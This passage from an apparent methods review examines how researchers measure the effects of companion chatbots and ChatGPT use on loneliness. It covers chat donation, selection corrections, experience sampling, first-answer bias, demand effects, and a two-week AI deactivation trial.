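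The researchers checked whether the timing of the measurements mattered. They simulated chatbot use at points between the two surveys by mixing each person's first and second answers. The link with later wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as the first answer received more weight. Either a real effect of recent use or shared errors in the second survey would produce that pattern. The simulation can't be used to distinguish these explanations because it contains no new observations.

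Asking about contact in both surveys would have required one more question. A third survey would have allowed a model that separates Carla from Dan. Randomly assigning people to give up AI, as Zhao and colleagues did, tests displacement more directly.

### Donating chats through a browser

In an earlier study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once and offered them an extra $20 for their chat histories. In this method, called data donation, users export their own records from a service and give them to researchers, who don't need the company's cooperation.

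Participants installed a Chrome extension that exported their conversations to a file on their own computers. They could look through the file, remove anything sensitive and choose which conversations to share before uploading it at the end of the survey. Nothing reached the researchers before that upload. 237 people donated 4,664 sessions with 464,687 messages, an average of nearly 2,000 messages each.

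There was too much text to read by hand, so the researchers ran a language model on their own server to summarise each session, then used GPT-4o to sort the summaries into types of use. Human annotators who checked samples agreed with 97% of the summaries and 93% of the classifications.

The donated chats showed how much a single survey question can miss. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words like "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship, and 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Donors needed only one such conversation out of about 20 to be counted, though, and role-play is hard to classify. In one donated session, the user and the chatbot played a prince and a goblin girl who had swapped bodies and were having a romance, and it's hard to say whether the user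 wanted company or a good story.

All three measures of companionship were associated with lower wellbeing. The coefficients were −0.48 for people's stated main purpose, −0.32 for their own descriptions and −0.27 for the share of companionship sessions in their chats. The last figure matters most because a bad mood on the day of the survey can't alter conversations from months earlier, so shared survey error is a less likely explanation for the link. It doesn't show which came first, since unhappy people may turn to AI for companionship.

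The results for intensity are harder to reconcile. In the earlier study, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing (0.27), once companionship was held constant. In the year-long study, more intensive use at follow-up was associated with lower wellbeing. The results may differ because the first analysis compares different people at one time, while the second adjusts for how each person felt a year before. The intensity scale may also contribute. One of its seven items is "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots", and people who are happy with their lives may find it easier to agree with that.

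### The privacy cost

Donated chats can be extremely private. Of the conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. Zhang and colleagues kept the raw text on their own servers and published only paraphrased examples. But the summaries presumably went to an outside provider, because a university can't run GPT-4o itself. A summary of someone's account of childhood abuse is sensitive even if it doesn't name them.

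Donors can consent only for themselves. A person who tells a chatbot about her husband's drinking and then donates the chat has also shared his private information. Redaction reduces this risk, but it also removes the passages that researchers studying harm would most want to see.

### Who donates, and what the correction assumes

About one in five participants donated chats. Zhang and colleagues write in the text that donors were more intensive users than non-donors, but the regression they cite and the caption of its table both say the opposite. The table below converts the regression's coefficients into changes in the odds of donating for each one-unit increase in a characteristic, holding the others constant.

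| Characteristic | Coefficient | Change in odds of donating | Included in the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.57 | 43% lower | No |
| Self-disclosure | 0.38 | 46% higher | No |
| Wellbeing | −0.19 | 17% lower | No |
| Being single | 0.40 | 49% higher | Yes |
| Length of time on Character.AI | 0.25 | 28% higher | Yes |

So the donated chats over-represent unhappy people who tell chatbots a lot, and under-represent the most intensive users, whom critics of companion chatbots worry about most.

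The researchers tried to fix this with a Heckman correction, a method from economics. It begins with an equation that predicts each person's chance of donating. Someone who donated despite a low predicted chance must have had a strong reason that the equation doesn't include. The method estimates the strength of these unmeasured reasons by assuming that they follow a bell curve. They average 0.80 SD above the mean for donors with a predicted chance of 50%, and 1.75 SD above it for donors with a chance of 10%. Researchers then include this estimate when they analyse wellbeing. If the unmeasured reasons for donating are also linked to feeling worse, the correction should account for this.

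This correction works best when the first equation includes something that affects donation but not wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues used only gender, age, relationship status and time on the platform, all of which also appear in the wellbeing analysis, so the correction depends almost entirely on the bell-curve assumption, which nobody can check. It also leaves out the three characteristics at the top of the table, although the survey measured them for every participant. Giving extra weight to donors who resembled typical non-donors would have used that information.

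The year-long study used the same method for dropout, with a better equation. The equation included wellbeing, intensity and self-disclosure at the start, along with the number of tasks each person had completed successfully on Prolific. That number strongly predicted who would return and probably has little to do with how happy they are. Neither correction can rule out hidden differences that don't follow a bell curve.

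### The case for asking people to look back

Retrospective questionnaires are still useful despite these problems, because loneliness is a feeling and records of behaviour are only indirect evidence of it. If a donated chat shows that someone typed "I'm so lonely" to a chatbot playing a fictional character, a researcher still has to ask them whether they meant it.

Russell's tests of the UCLA scale also supported its reliability and validity, and nobody has yet shown the same for a count of chatbot messages. If the concern is that companion chatbots slowly make people's lives lonelier, asking how someone has felt over several months is more relevant than asking how they feel at a particular moment.

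Cost also matters. Participants in the year-long Character.AI study received $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second, or about $9,100 in total before fees and staff time. In the earlier study, bonuses for the 237 people who donated chats totaled $4,740, more than the combined payments to all 1,131 people for the survey.

Questionnaires also reach people whom other methods lose. In the year-long study, 108 of the 439 participants who returned had stopped using chatbots. They could still report how they were doing, but they would have disappeared from the company's own logs. Folk and Dunn could also include the large majority who didn't use chatbots socially at all, and people who used several chatbots.

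Some of this defence applies better to questionnaires in general than to these studies. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with one question. To keep their surveys short, the Character.AI researchers took six questions from a longer inventory, one for each aspect of wellbeing they wanted to cover. Evidence that a full scale is valid doesn't automatically apply to a single question. Answers about amounts of time are probably the least accurate in both Character.AI surveys, because a person can know they have been lonely since March without knowing whether they chatted for 50 or 80 minutes a day last week.

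## Experience sampling of companion chatbots: relief in the moment and loneliness over weeks

Experience sampling can detect changes that come and go within an hour, such as feeling better right after a chat, which surveys four months apart would miss. Three experiments, lasting one to three weeks, have tested companion chatbots. In one, people felt less lonely after each day's chat. In the other two, using a chatbot made no detectable difference to loneliness. Differences in when the researchers asked about loneliness, and what period they asked about, explain much of the apparent conflict.

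### Asking before and after each chat

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 1,072 people to three groups. For a week, 406 people chatted for 15 minutes a day with Jessie, a caring chatbot character that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and stored notes on what each user had told it. About 420 others only reported their loneliness once a day. The remaining 246 only predicted how they would feel before and after such chats.

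Participants rated three items from the UCLA scale, such as "I feel left out", on a 100-point scale for how they felt at that moment. The chatbot group did this just before and just after each session. Averaged over the week, their scores fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, a difference of 5.9 points or 0.20 SD. The drop was statistically significant on all seven days. Their scores after chatting were also lower than the control group's, but clearly lower on only four days.

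The scores from before each chat are more informative about lasting effects, because about a day had usually passed since the previous session, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't compare them with the control group's scores. Their published coefficients imply that the control group averaged about 36 over the week, almost the same as the chatbot group before its sessions, so the relief seems to have worn off by the next day.

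Loneliness also fell in the control group, by about 1.4 points a day. The total drop from the first day to the last was 8.5 points, more than the relief from a chat. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. If the relief from chatting had accumulated, the gap between the two groups should have widened during the week, but it didn't. One abstract of the research says the chatbot "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", while another version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the data better.

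A larger share of people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%). The before-and-after comparison doesn't depend on the control group, but the people who left may have disliked the chats. The results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts' answers.

In a separate one-off experiment, the researchers compared 15 minutes of talking to a chatbot with 15 minutes of talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points after talking to the chatbot and 7.1 after talking to a stranger, and rose by 4.9 among people who did nothing. It fell by 3.1 among people who watched YouTube, which was not significant, but that group had only 37 people. Talking to a chatbot may therefore reduce loneliness as much as talking to a stranger over 15 minutes, but not over two weeks.

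De Freitas and colleagues also concluded that people underestimate how much chatbots help, but the evidence is mixed. In the one-off experiment, people felt less lonely after using the chatbot than they had predicted, but YouTube viewers underestimated the benefit of watching by nearly as much. In the week-long trial, the predictions came from people who had only imagined the chats. They expected loneliness to drop by 4.4 points, while users reported a drop of 5.9. The difference was significant when the researchers pooled all the daily answers, but not in a model that accounted for each person having answered seven times.

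### Two weeks with a chatbot, a peer or a journal

In a trial published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues (2026) tested whether daily relief accumulates over time. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted Sam, a chatbot that replied attentively, validated their feelings and remembered earlier conversations. Others texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day.

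Students completed the UCLA scale before the trial and on day 15, and a short survey each day, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other two groups. If the students had started at around 2 on the four-point scale, these falls would be about 0.18 and 0.04 points.

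Without the journal group, the researchers might have credited Sam with a small benefit.

Sam did improve students' mood in one respect, since they reported less negative mood than those who kept a journal. UBC News and Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, place this improvement right after the chats, while Metko, in a research newsletter, places it at the end of the study. Only in the second case would it be evidence of a benefit that lasts. Li favours the first reading, and compared the chatbot to a "digital painkiller" in an interview with Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*

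With about 99 students per group, the trial could have missed a small effect. If scores before and after the trial correlate at 0.73, as in Russell's data, two groups would need to differ by about 0.2 SD for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The peer result is also less precise than one from the same number of unconnected students, because two students who text each other are likely to have similar experiences.

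The comparison between Sam and a peer also involved more than texting. Petrova notes that the student pairs met briefly in person before they began, and about a third exchanged contact details by the end. Some may have become less lonely because they had made a friend on campus. According to Hepburn, 33% of the pairs kept texting in the week after the trial, while 14% of those assigned to Sam and 3% of those assigned to keep a journal continued. Most of the students had not been very lonely to begin with, so Sam might have helped people with fewer chances to meet others.

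The researchers used a language model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam scored higher for empathy than the human partners, so a lack of warmth in its messages doesn't explain the result. But students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, gave Fortune (2026) a different explanation, that people don't get a sense of being known from a chatbot. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, though, users gave a companion chatbot 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, against 25 for an unemotional assistant. Feeling heard may be enough for relief in the moment but not for a lasting connection.

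### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games in a trial that surveyed participants on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, too rarely to count as experience sampling. The two groups' loneliness scores didn't differ. Lack of use doesn't explain this, since participants in both groups completed their daily ten minutes on an average of 6.6 days a week.

The same surveys included three questions about the present, such as "I want or need company right now", with answers from 1 to 5. On these, the chatbot group did score higher, averaging 1.95 on day 7 against 1.46 for the word games group. The gap was similar on day 14 but no longer significant by day 21. Chatting with Replika may have made people want company, which could lead them to ring a friend, or it may have left them unsatisfied. It's unclear which explanation is right because nobody recorded what participants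 did next.

| Trial | Participants | Daily task | Loneliness question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1,072 at the start; 676 finished the week in the chatbot and control groups | 15 minutes with Jessie, or only a survey | Three items about now, before and after each chat | Down 5.9 points out of 100 after chats |
| Li and colleagues | 296 | Texting Sam, texting a peer, or one sentence in a journal | UCLA scale, before the trial and on day 15 | Down about 9% with a peer, 2% with Sam or a journal |
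| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 at the start; 155 finished | Ten minutes of Replika or word games | 20 UCLA items on days 1, 7, 14 and 21 | No significant difference |

### How relief can leave the average unchanged

Two invented people, Elena and Femi, chat with a companion chatbot every evening for two weeks. Each cell gives one person's loneliness out of 100 just before and just after a chat.

| | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 14 |
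|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 40 → 34 | 40 → 34 | 40 → 34 |
| Femi | 40 → 34 | 43 → 37 | 46 → 40 |

Elena and Femi both feel six points less lonely after every chat. Elena is as lonely before her last chat as she was before her first, but Femi has become so much lonelier that, by day 14, a chat only returns him to the level he started at. A researcher who looked only at changes within sessions would report the same benefit for both.

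If Elena's six points of relief fade evenly over two hours, they average three points during that time and lower her average over 16 waking hours by less than 0.4 points. Scores in the week-long trial had an SD of roughly 30 points (5.9 divided by 0.20), so the effect would be about 0.01 SD, far too small for any of these trials to detect. To lower her average by even 0.1 SD, the relief would have to last at full strength for eight hours every day.

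A harm assessment should therefore give most weight to how lonely people are between chats. The health risks that WHO links to loneliness presumably build up over months or years, so fifteen minutes of relief is unlikely to offset a gradual rise in loneliness like Femi's. Relief still has value, especially for someone who is miserable at 3 a.m. and has nobody to call. But the assessment should report it separately as a benefit, partly because it may be what keeps Femi coming back to the chatbot.

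Ignoring relief would make a comforting chatbot look useless. Counting only relief is a worse error in a safety test, because it could make a chatbot that slowly isolates people look safe. Sampling loneliness at random moments avoids both errors, because it counts relief in proportion to how long it lasts.

Random sampling also lets researchers measure recall bias, by prompting people for two weeks and then asking them to rate their average loneliness over that period. If someone's answers averaged 39 but they remember 47, their recall error is 8 points, provided the moments they answered were typical. If chatbot users in a trial overestimated by 8 points and journal writers by 5, the recalled ratings would make the chatbot look 3 points worse than it was compared with journaling. A gap between the UCLA scale and the average of momentary answers is harder to interpret, because the scale asks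 how often people feel lonely in general, not how lonely they were during those two weeks.

### When to send the prompts

*Stress Detection Using Experience Sampling* describes three options for when researchers send prompts: at fixed times, at random times or after particular events. Fixed prompts are easy to fit into a routine, but they cover only part of the day. If someone chats only at ten each evening, they will always answer a nine o'clock evening survey nearly a day after their last chat.

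Random prompts cover the whole day. *Evidence That a Psychopathology Interactome Has Diagnostic Value, Predicting Clinical Needs* divided the hours from 7:30 a.m. to 10:30 p.m. into ten 90-minute blocks, and a wristwatch beeped at a random moment in each. Participants had 15 minutes to answer. The researchers discarded later replies, because people would by then have been relying on memory, and excluded anyone with fewer than 20 valid answers out of 60.

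On this schedule, two or three of a person's 140 prompts over two weeks would arrive during a chat, because a daily 15-minute chat takes up one sixtieth of a 15-hour day. About nine would arrive in the hour after a chat. Researchers might be able to estimate how quickly relief fades if they combined these answers across many people.

Event-triggered prompts solve this problem by arriving when something of interest happens. *Detecting and Understanding Social Influence During Drinking Situations* describes a plan to detect contact between peers with Bluetooth sensors and send a survey after 15 minutes. A shorter threshold would have caught more encounters but tired participants with more surveys. A study of AI could send a question whenever someone closes a chatbot app. This method alone can't show how the person feels on days without a chat, so it works best alongside random prompts.

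Few researchers have used these methods to study AI. *Psychological Effects of AI in Everyday Environments*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, is prompting people in daily life about their absorption in tasks rather than their loneliness. Diefenbach et al. had 32 students keep a ten-day diary of their encounters with AI. Li's team surveyed people once a day, as did Zhao and colleagues in their deactivation trial. No published study yet appears to measure AI users' loneliness several times a day, so how long the relief lasts remains unknown.

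### Missed prompts and busy people

*Daily-Life Social Experiences as a Potential Mediator* reports that participants typically answer 70% to 80% of prompts, and attributes its own lower rate partly to not paying people per survey. More frequent surveys give a more detailed picture but require more effort from participants. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden* notes that studies of how mood fluctuates usually involve seven to ten surveys a day, while some other studies of mood use only one to three. In *A mixed-methods investigation of an ecological momentary assessment protocol for cigarette-smoking youth*, 29% of participants said they were often busy when a survey arrived, and 28% said there were too many questions.

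Missing answers can distort the results because people don't skip prompts at random. Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, used more than 400 facts about 592 people, their behaviour and their surroundings to predict whether they would answer a given survey. Across more than 25,000 observations, the predictions were better than chance. *Restoration in Its Natural Context* gives driving and time pressure as examples of when people dismiss prompts.

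Socialising could be another reason for missed prompts. Suppose a student spends 30% of her time with friends, when her loneliness score is 20, and the rest alone, when it is 40. Her true average is 34. If she answers 90% of prompts when alone but only 50% when with friends, her answers will average about 36, and she will appear to spend 19% of her time with friends. Her overall response rate would still look acceptable, at 78%.

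If a trial then led her to spend 40% of her time with friends, her answers would put the figure at 27%. The researchers would see a rise of about 8 percentage points when the true rise was 10. The bias could also go the other way if someone felt too miserable to answer on their worst evenings. Phone sensors can help by showing where people were when they didn't answer. Researchers can also ask participants about the answers they missed. Drexl et al. (2025) analysed missing answers in studies of young people and recommend taking participants' views into account.

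### Inflated first answers

People often report more distress the first time they answer a questionnaire than the second. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues tested whether the first answers are too high or the later ones too low in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports* (2018). They studied law graduates and their partners around a bar exam. Most of the couples began a daily diary five weeks before the exam, while smaller, randomly chosen groups started answering the same questions later.

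One group of 34 couples started a week after the exam, when most of the graduates were on holiday. On their first morning of the diary, these graduates reported anxiety 0.84 SD higher than graduates who had been keeping it for weeks. Since there was little left to be anxious about, the first answers were probably too high. Across the comparisons in this study, the median inflation was 0.54 SD for negative feelings and physical symptoms, 0.07 SD for positive feelings and zero for hours spent studying. But in a second study, of 246 college students, first reports of study time were inflated by 0.43 SD.

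Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, repeated the test with 5,285 people across three studies. In one study, they recruited everyone on a Monday and randomly assigned them to start on Tuesday or Wednesday. On Wednesday, first-time respondents averaged 2.36 out of 5 for anxiety, compared with 2.02 for those responding for the second time, a difference of 0.33 SD. The two groups' ratings of liveliness and cheerfulness were almost the same.

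Other research suggests that the bias is less general. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (2022) combines seven experience-sampling studies of people of different ages and reports average effects between −0.05 and 0.14 SD. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no inflation either. Comparing people's first answers with their own later ones is weaker evidence than randomising start dates, because their feelings may change in between. But Anvari and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 1,200 women that found no inflation. Researchers should therefore check whether the bias is present in their own data, as there is no standard amount they can subtract to correct for it.

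None of these studies measured loneliness. Agreeing with "I feel left out" right now seems closer to reporting anxiety, while the full UCLA scale asks for a more general judgement. *No initial elevation on personality self reports in an online convenience sample* (Anvari et al., 2024) found that first answers about personality and life satisfaction were not strongly inflated. If loneliness follows the same pattern, the before-and-after scores of De Freitas and colleagues are more likely to be affected by inflated first answers than those of Li's team.

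The data from the week with Jessie partly fit this. Loneliness dropped especially sharply on day 1, when the score before the chat was each person's first answer. The drops on the other six days were smaller and similar to one another. An inflated first answer can't explain those drops, or why the control group's average kept falling, from 37.1 on day 2 to 33.1 on day 5. Something else also lowered the scores, perhaps boredom with the questions or a real benefit from the check-ins.

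This problem may affect even randomised trials. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* reports that the average answer and the amount of variation both differed between the first day and a week later, and warns that such patterns could affect comparisons with control groups. For example, a trial that admitted only people with high first scores would recruit some who weren't especially lonely.

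### Frequent prompts and recorded chats

If answering questions changes how people feel, asking more often might have a larger effect. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* reviews experiments that randomly varied the number of prompts. Most found no effect on feelings such as anxiety, anger or pain, but in one, the change in people's happiness depended on both the number of prompts and how depressed or neurotic they were. So prompts can affect people differently even when the average effect is zero.

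These experiments also can't rule out an effect that occurs no matter how many prompts people receive. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* found that participants became clearer about their own emotions over time, regardless of how often they answered. A lonely person who learns to recognise loneliness could report more of it without feeling any worse.

Recording chats may change behaviour more directly, since people who expect someone to read their chats may leave out an affair, debts or suicidal thoughts. Guingrich and Graziano tried to avoid this by asking for transcripts only at the end. But participants still had reason to be careful from the first day, because they had to upload time-stamped screenshots from the start and end of each session and the researchers had asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive.

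Guingrich and Graziano didn't test the effect of recording, so its size is still a guess. Researchers could test it directly by telling a random half of users in advance that they will be asked to share their chats, then asking everyone for the chats at the end. If the half told in advance had disclosed less, the difference would show the effect of expecting a reader. The test would work only if similar people from both halves agreed to share, since those who refused might have the most to hide.

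### Which designs remove reactivity

De Freitas and colleagues checked for one form of reactivity by dropping the loneliness questions that came before the chat. The 713 participants used either the companion or a basic chatbot that handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversions. Afterwards, companion users scored 25.6 for loneliness and the others 36.9. This 11.3-point gap was no smaller than the 9.6-point gap in a similar experiment that kept those questions, so asking about loneliness first doesn't seem to have created the relief.

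Other designs deal with different parts of the problem.

| Design | What it removes or measures | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions for the control group | Removes reactivity that is equal in both groups | Reactivity that differs between groups |
| Random start dates | Measures inflation of first answers | Later effects of repeated questions |
| Practice surveys before the baseline | Removes most inflation from the baseline | Any real change caused by the practice |
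| No question before the chat | Removes the effect of that question | No record of each person's starting point |
| Random number of prompts | Measures the effect of extra prompts | Any effect common to all schedules |
| Transcript request only at the end | Reduces self-censorship during chats | Caution among users who expect such a request |

Researchers can estimate the effect of answering questions throughout a trial by giving some people only a final survey. Suppose they split both the chatbot and journal groups this way. Among people with daily surveys, the chatbot group ends 0.10 SD less lonely than the journal group, but among those with only a final survey, the two groups are equally lonely. The chatbot would then have helped only in combination with the daily surveys, so ordinary users, who aren't surveyed, shouldn't expect the benefit. Detecting this would take a large sample because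 the estimate is a difference between two differences. With four equal groups, its standard error is twice that of a simple chatbot-versus-journal comparison that uses everyone, so the same precision would take four times as many people.

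## Two weeks without AI assistants: surveys, daily reports and browser logs in one trial

The companion trials gave people a chatbot to see what would change. We can learn little from them about someone who has used ChatGPT at work every day for two years. In their deactivation experiment, published in November 2026, Zhao and colleagues instead paid regular users to stop. Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, told Dolan that companionship is only a small part of what people do with AI assistants, and that it was still unclear how more mundane uses affect wellbeing (*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, 2026).

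The trial ran from May to July 2026 with 625 American ChatGPT users, who all reported using it for at least 15 minutes a day. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and a control group of 319 to give them up for one day. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants but had no part in the design or analysis, and the team had chosen to study ChatGPT before receiving the grant.

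| Method | What it measured | When |
|---|---|---|
| Survey waves | Loneliness, emotional state, wellbeing | Before the break, four times during it, two weeks after it |
| The three longest of those surveys | Social support, in-person contact, satisfaction with contact, work, AI use | Before the break, halfway through, at the end |
| Daily reports | Mood, number of people met, time socialising, time working | Once before the break, then on ten days of it |
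| Browser extension | ChatGPT messages sent during the break | Throughout the break |
| Shared ChatGPT records | Messages, sessions, time spent | Two weeks before the break and two weeks after |

The trial measured loneliness only in the survey waves, using the UCLA scale. In an experiment on giving up Facebook, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2019) regularly texted people to ask how lonely they felt at that moment, from 1 to 10. A similar question in the daily reports would have shown whether loneliness fell on days when people had more company.

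### Less lonely, with more company

Each effect below is the average change in the two-week group minus the average change in the control group. The follow-up figure compares the groups' later scores after adjusting for their starting scores.

| Outcome | Method | Effect (SD) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the break | Survey waves | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks later | Follow-up survey | −0.16 | 0.016 |
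| In-person interactions | Surveys | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | Surveys | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Social interactions per day | Daily reports | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time socialising per day | Daily reports | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time working per day | Daily reports | −0.05 | 0.58 |

A p-value of 0.028 for the first figure implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. The interval for the follow-up runs from about −0.30 to −0.03. The two intervals overlap heavily, and the follow-up is missing 183 of the original participants, so the larger figure is no evidence that the benefit grew after people went back to AI. Dolan notes that the researchers had sized the trial to detect effects of 0.30 SD. When a trial that small detects a weaker effect, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because a lower estimate would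 not have been statistically significant.

The researchers had planned to compare only the first and last surveys in their main analysis, but switched to a model that used every survey wave. They report that the planned comparison, weighted for dropout, gave estimates of similar size in the same direction.

Emotional state and broader wellbeing didn't clearly change, either during the break or two weeks later. One of the two ideas the trial tested was that AI saves people time, which they then spend with friends. If so, participants should have worked longer and spent less time with friends when they lost access to AI, but working time didn't clearly change and time with friends didn't fall.

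Averaged over the two weeks, the break increased time spent socialising by 0.13 SD, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.077), although the abstract calls the increase significant. The trend was significant, with the gap between the groups widening by 0.024 SD a day. If the gap grew in a straight line, it went from about −0.03 SD on the first day to 0.29 SD on the last. The gap in the number of interactions also widened, but more slowly.

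The gap may have grown because people need time to change their routines. It could also have grown because the control group, who had been back on ChatGPT for days and had little money at stake, filled in the form less carefully over time and left out brief conversations, such as a chat with a neighbour.

In both the daily reports and the surveys, people in the two-week group reported seeing more of others. Recall bias is therefore a less likely explanation, since people can remember in the evening whom they met that day. A demand effect could still have influenced both measures, because the same people answered both and knew what they had given up.

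The two kinds of self-report can also give different results, as they did in the Facebook experiment. People who gave up Facebook for four weeks scored 0.09 SD higher on an index of wellbeing based mostly on questions about the past four weeks. Their answers to the text messages were only 0.01 to 0.06 SD better, and none of the differences was significant.

### What people reported and what ChatGPT recorded

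Two weeks after the break, people in the two-week group reported using AI much less than the control group did, but ChatGPT records showed no significant difference between the groups.

| Measure at follow-up | People (two-week group / control) | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported time on AI | 442 (233 / 209) | −0.43 | < 0.001 |
| Logged time on ChatGPT | 326 (172 / 154) | −0.11 | 0.80 |
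| Logged messages | 326 (172 / 154) | −0.04 | 0.86 |
| Logged sessions | 326 (172 / 154) | −0.04 | 0.69 |

The figure for logged time is too imprecise to show that people had exaggerated. A difference of −0.11 with a p-value of 0.80 implies a standard error of about 0.45, so the confidence interval runs from roughly −1.0 to 0.8 and easily includes −0.43.

The two figures are probably in different units. With 326 people in two groups of similar size, a difference measured in SD should have a standard error of about 0.11, but the one implied here is about four times as large. Zhao and colleagues analysed the logarithm of logged use, so −0.11 most likely means about 11% less time on ChatGPT, with an interval from 63% less to more than twice as much. This interval is too wide to show whether people cut down.

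The session count is more informative. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.09 and, on the logarithmic scale, a confidence interval from 20% fewer sessions to 16% more. A large drop in how often people opened ChatGPT therefore looks unlikely, though they could have opened it as often and left sooner. The p-value itself needs checking, because the paper reports 0.686 before correction for multiple tests and 0.451 after. Such a correction can't lower a p-value, so one of the two must be a misprint.

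Differences between people who shared their browser records and those who didn't may explain part of the mismatch between reported and logged use, but hardly all of it. About 74% of follow-up respondents in each group shared their records, so neither group was more willing to share. If selective sharing explained the whole mismatch, reported use would not differ between the groups among the 326 sharers. The overall difference of −0.43 SD would then have to come entirely from the other 116 respondents, which would require an implausible difference of about −1.65 SD among them.

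People also reported on their use of AI in general, while the logs covered only ChatGPT. Someone who returned to ChatGPT but never reopened Gemini could truthfully report using less AI, even though their log showed no change.

The remaining explanation is misreporting, which need not involve lying. After two weeks without AI, people may see themselves as light users and so give lower estimates of their minutes. The Facebook experiment produced a very similar mismatch. About a month after it ended, people who had given up Facebook reported spending 23% less time on its mobile app than the control group. Allcott and colleagues had asked iPhone owners to read the figure off their phone's settings instead of estimating it, and among them the difference was 8% and not significant.

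Some of the change after the Facebook experiment was real, though. A week after it ended, 11% of the people who had been paid to stay away still had their accounts switched off, compared with 3% of the controls. I wouldn't treat either the reports or the logs from the two experiments as fully accurate, but the reports probably overstate how much people cut down.

This matters for loneliness because participants reported both their AI use and their loneliness in the same survey. If the two-week group adjusted their answers about AI use to match what a successful break should produce, they could have done the same with "I feel left out". If they answered accurately, the lower loneliness at follow-up is consistent with a lasting change in habits. Zhao and colleagues could help distinguish these explanations with data they already have by comparing reported and logged use for each of the 326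 people. A wider gap in the two-week group than in the control group would suggest that the break itself caused misreporting.

### Why nobody can be blinded to giving up AI

The trial could not hide from participants which group they were in, because giving up ChatGPT has no equivalent of a placebo pill. People in the two-week group had agreed to stop, saw a blocked page whenever they forgot, and then answered questions about their friends and their loneliness, so many could have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

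Correctly guessing what the researchers want does not by itself bias the result, because a shift in answers shared by both groups cancels out when they are compared. Allcott and colleagues explain that bias arises if the two groups differ in what they think the researchers want, or if participants work out which group they are in and answer to suit it.

The one-day break mainly addresses the first possibility. Zhao and colleagues took the idea from experiments on social media. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid one group to leave their accounts for six weeks and the control group for one week. Everyone therefore saw themselves as part of a deactivation study, and any effect of the process itself, such as the nuisance of setting it up, occurred in both groups.

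Participants know how long their break from AI lasted. When the loneliness questions arrive, someone on day 12 without AI has made an effort and may feel that it should have done some good, while someone who took a short break has been back on ChatGPT for a week and a half. The final survey also asked people to describe how their social interactions had changed. The survey halfway through had open questions too, and if they were similar, participants would have learned from them what the study was about with a week still to go.

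Participants didn't report a better mood, which is evidence against a strong demand effect, because people who wanted to help show that AI is bad for them would probably have reported one. But participants who had guessed that the study was specifically about social life would have had no reason to change their mood ratings.

### Putting a limit on demand

Researchers can also measure how much people change their answers to match what they think the researchers expect. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) reports seven online experiments in which about 19,000 people did standard economics tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. Some participants read that the researchers expected them to give or work more than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expected less.

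The true answer should lie between the answers of those two groups if people on average go along with the researchers' wishes instead of defying them, and if the hints in an ordinary study are weaker than an explicit statement. The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 SD and ranged from almost nothing to 0.29 SD depending on the task. When the researchers went further and said "You will do us a favor", the average gap rose to 0.6 SD.

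De Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects in typical experiments are probably small, but 0.13 SD is larger than the effect of the break on loneliness. The invented figures below show what would have happened if Zhao's participants had received such messages and changed their answers by that amount. Negative numbers mean a fall in loneliness.

| Message about what the researchers expect | Two-week group | Control group |
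|---|---|---|
| People will report less loneliness | −0.22 | −0.12 |
| People will report more loneliness | −0.09 | +0.01 |

The largest possible reduction in loneliness is 0.23, which comes from subtracting the control group's highest value (0.01) from the two-week group's lowest (−0.22). At the other extreme, subtracting the control group's lowest value (−0.12) from the two-week group's highest (−0.09) gives a slight increase of 0.03. An estimate of −0.10 would therefore fail this test, because the range includes zero. The follow-up estimate of −0.16 would pass, because its limits of −0.29 and −0.03 are both below zero. However, these limits don't account for ordinary sampling error.

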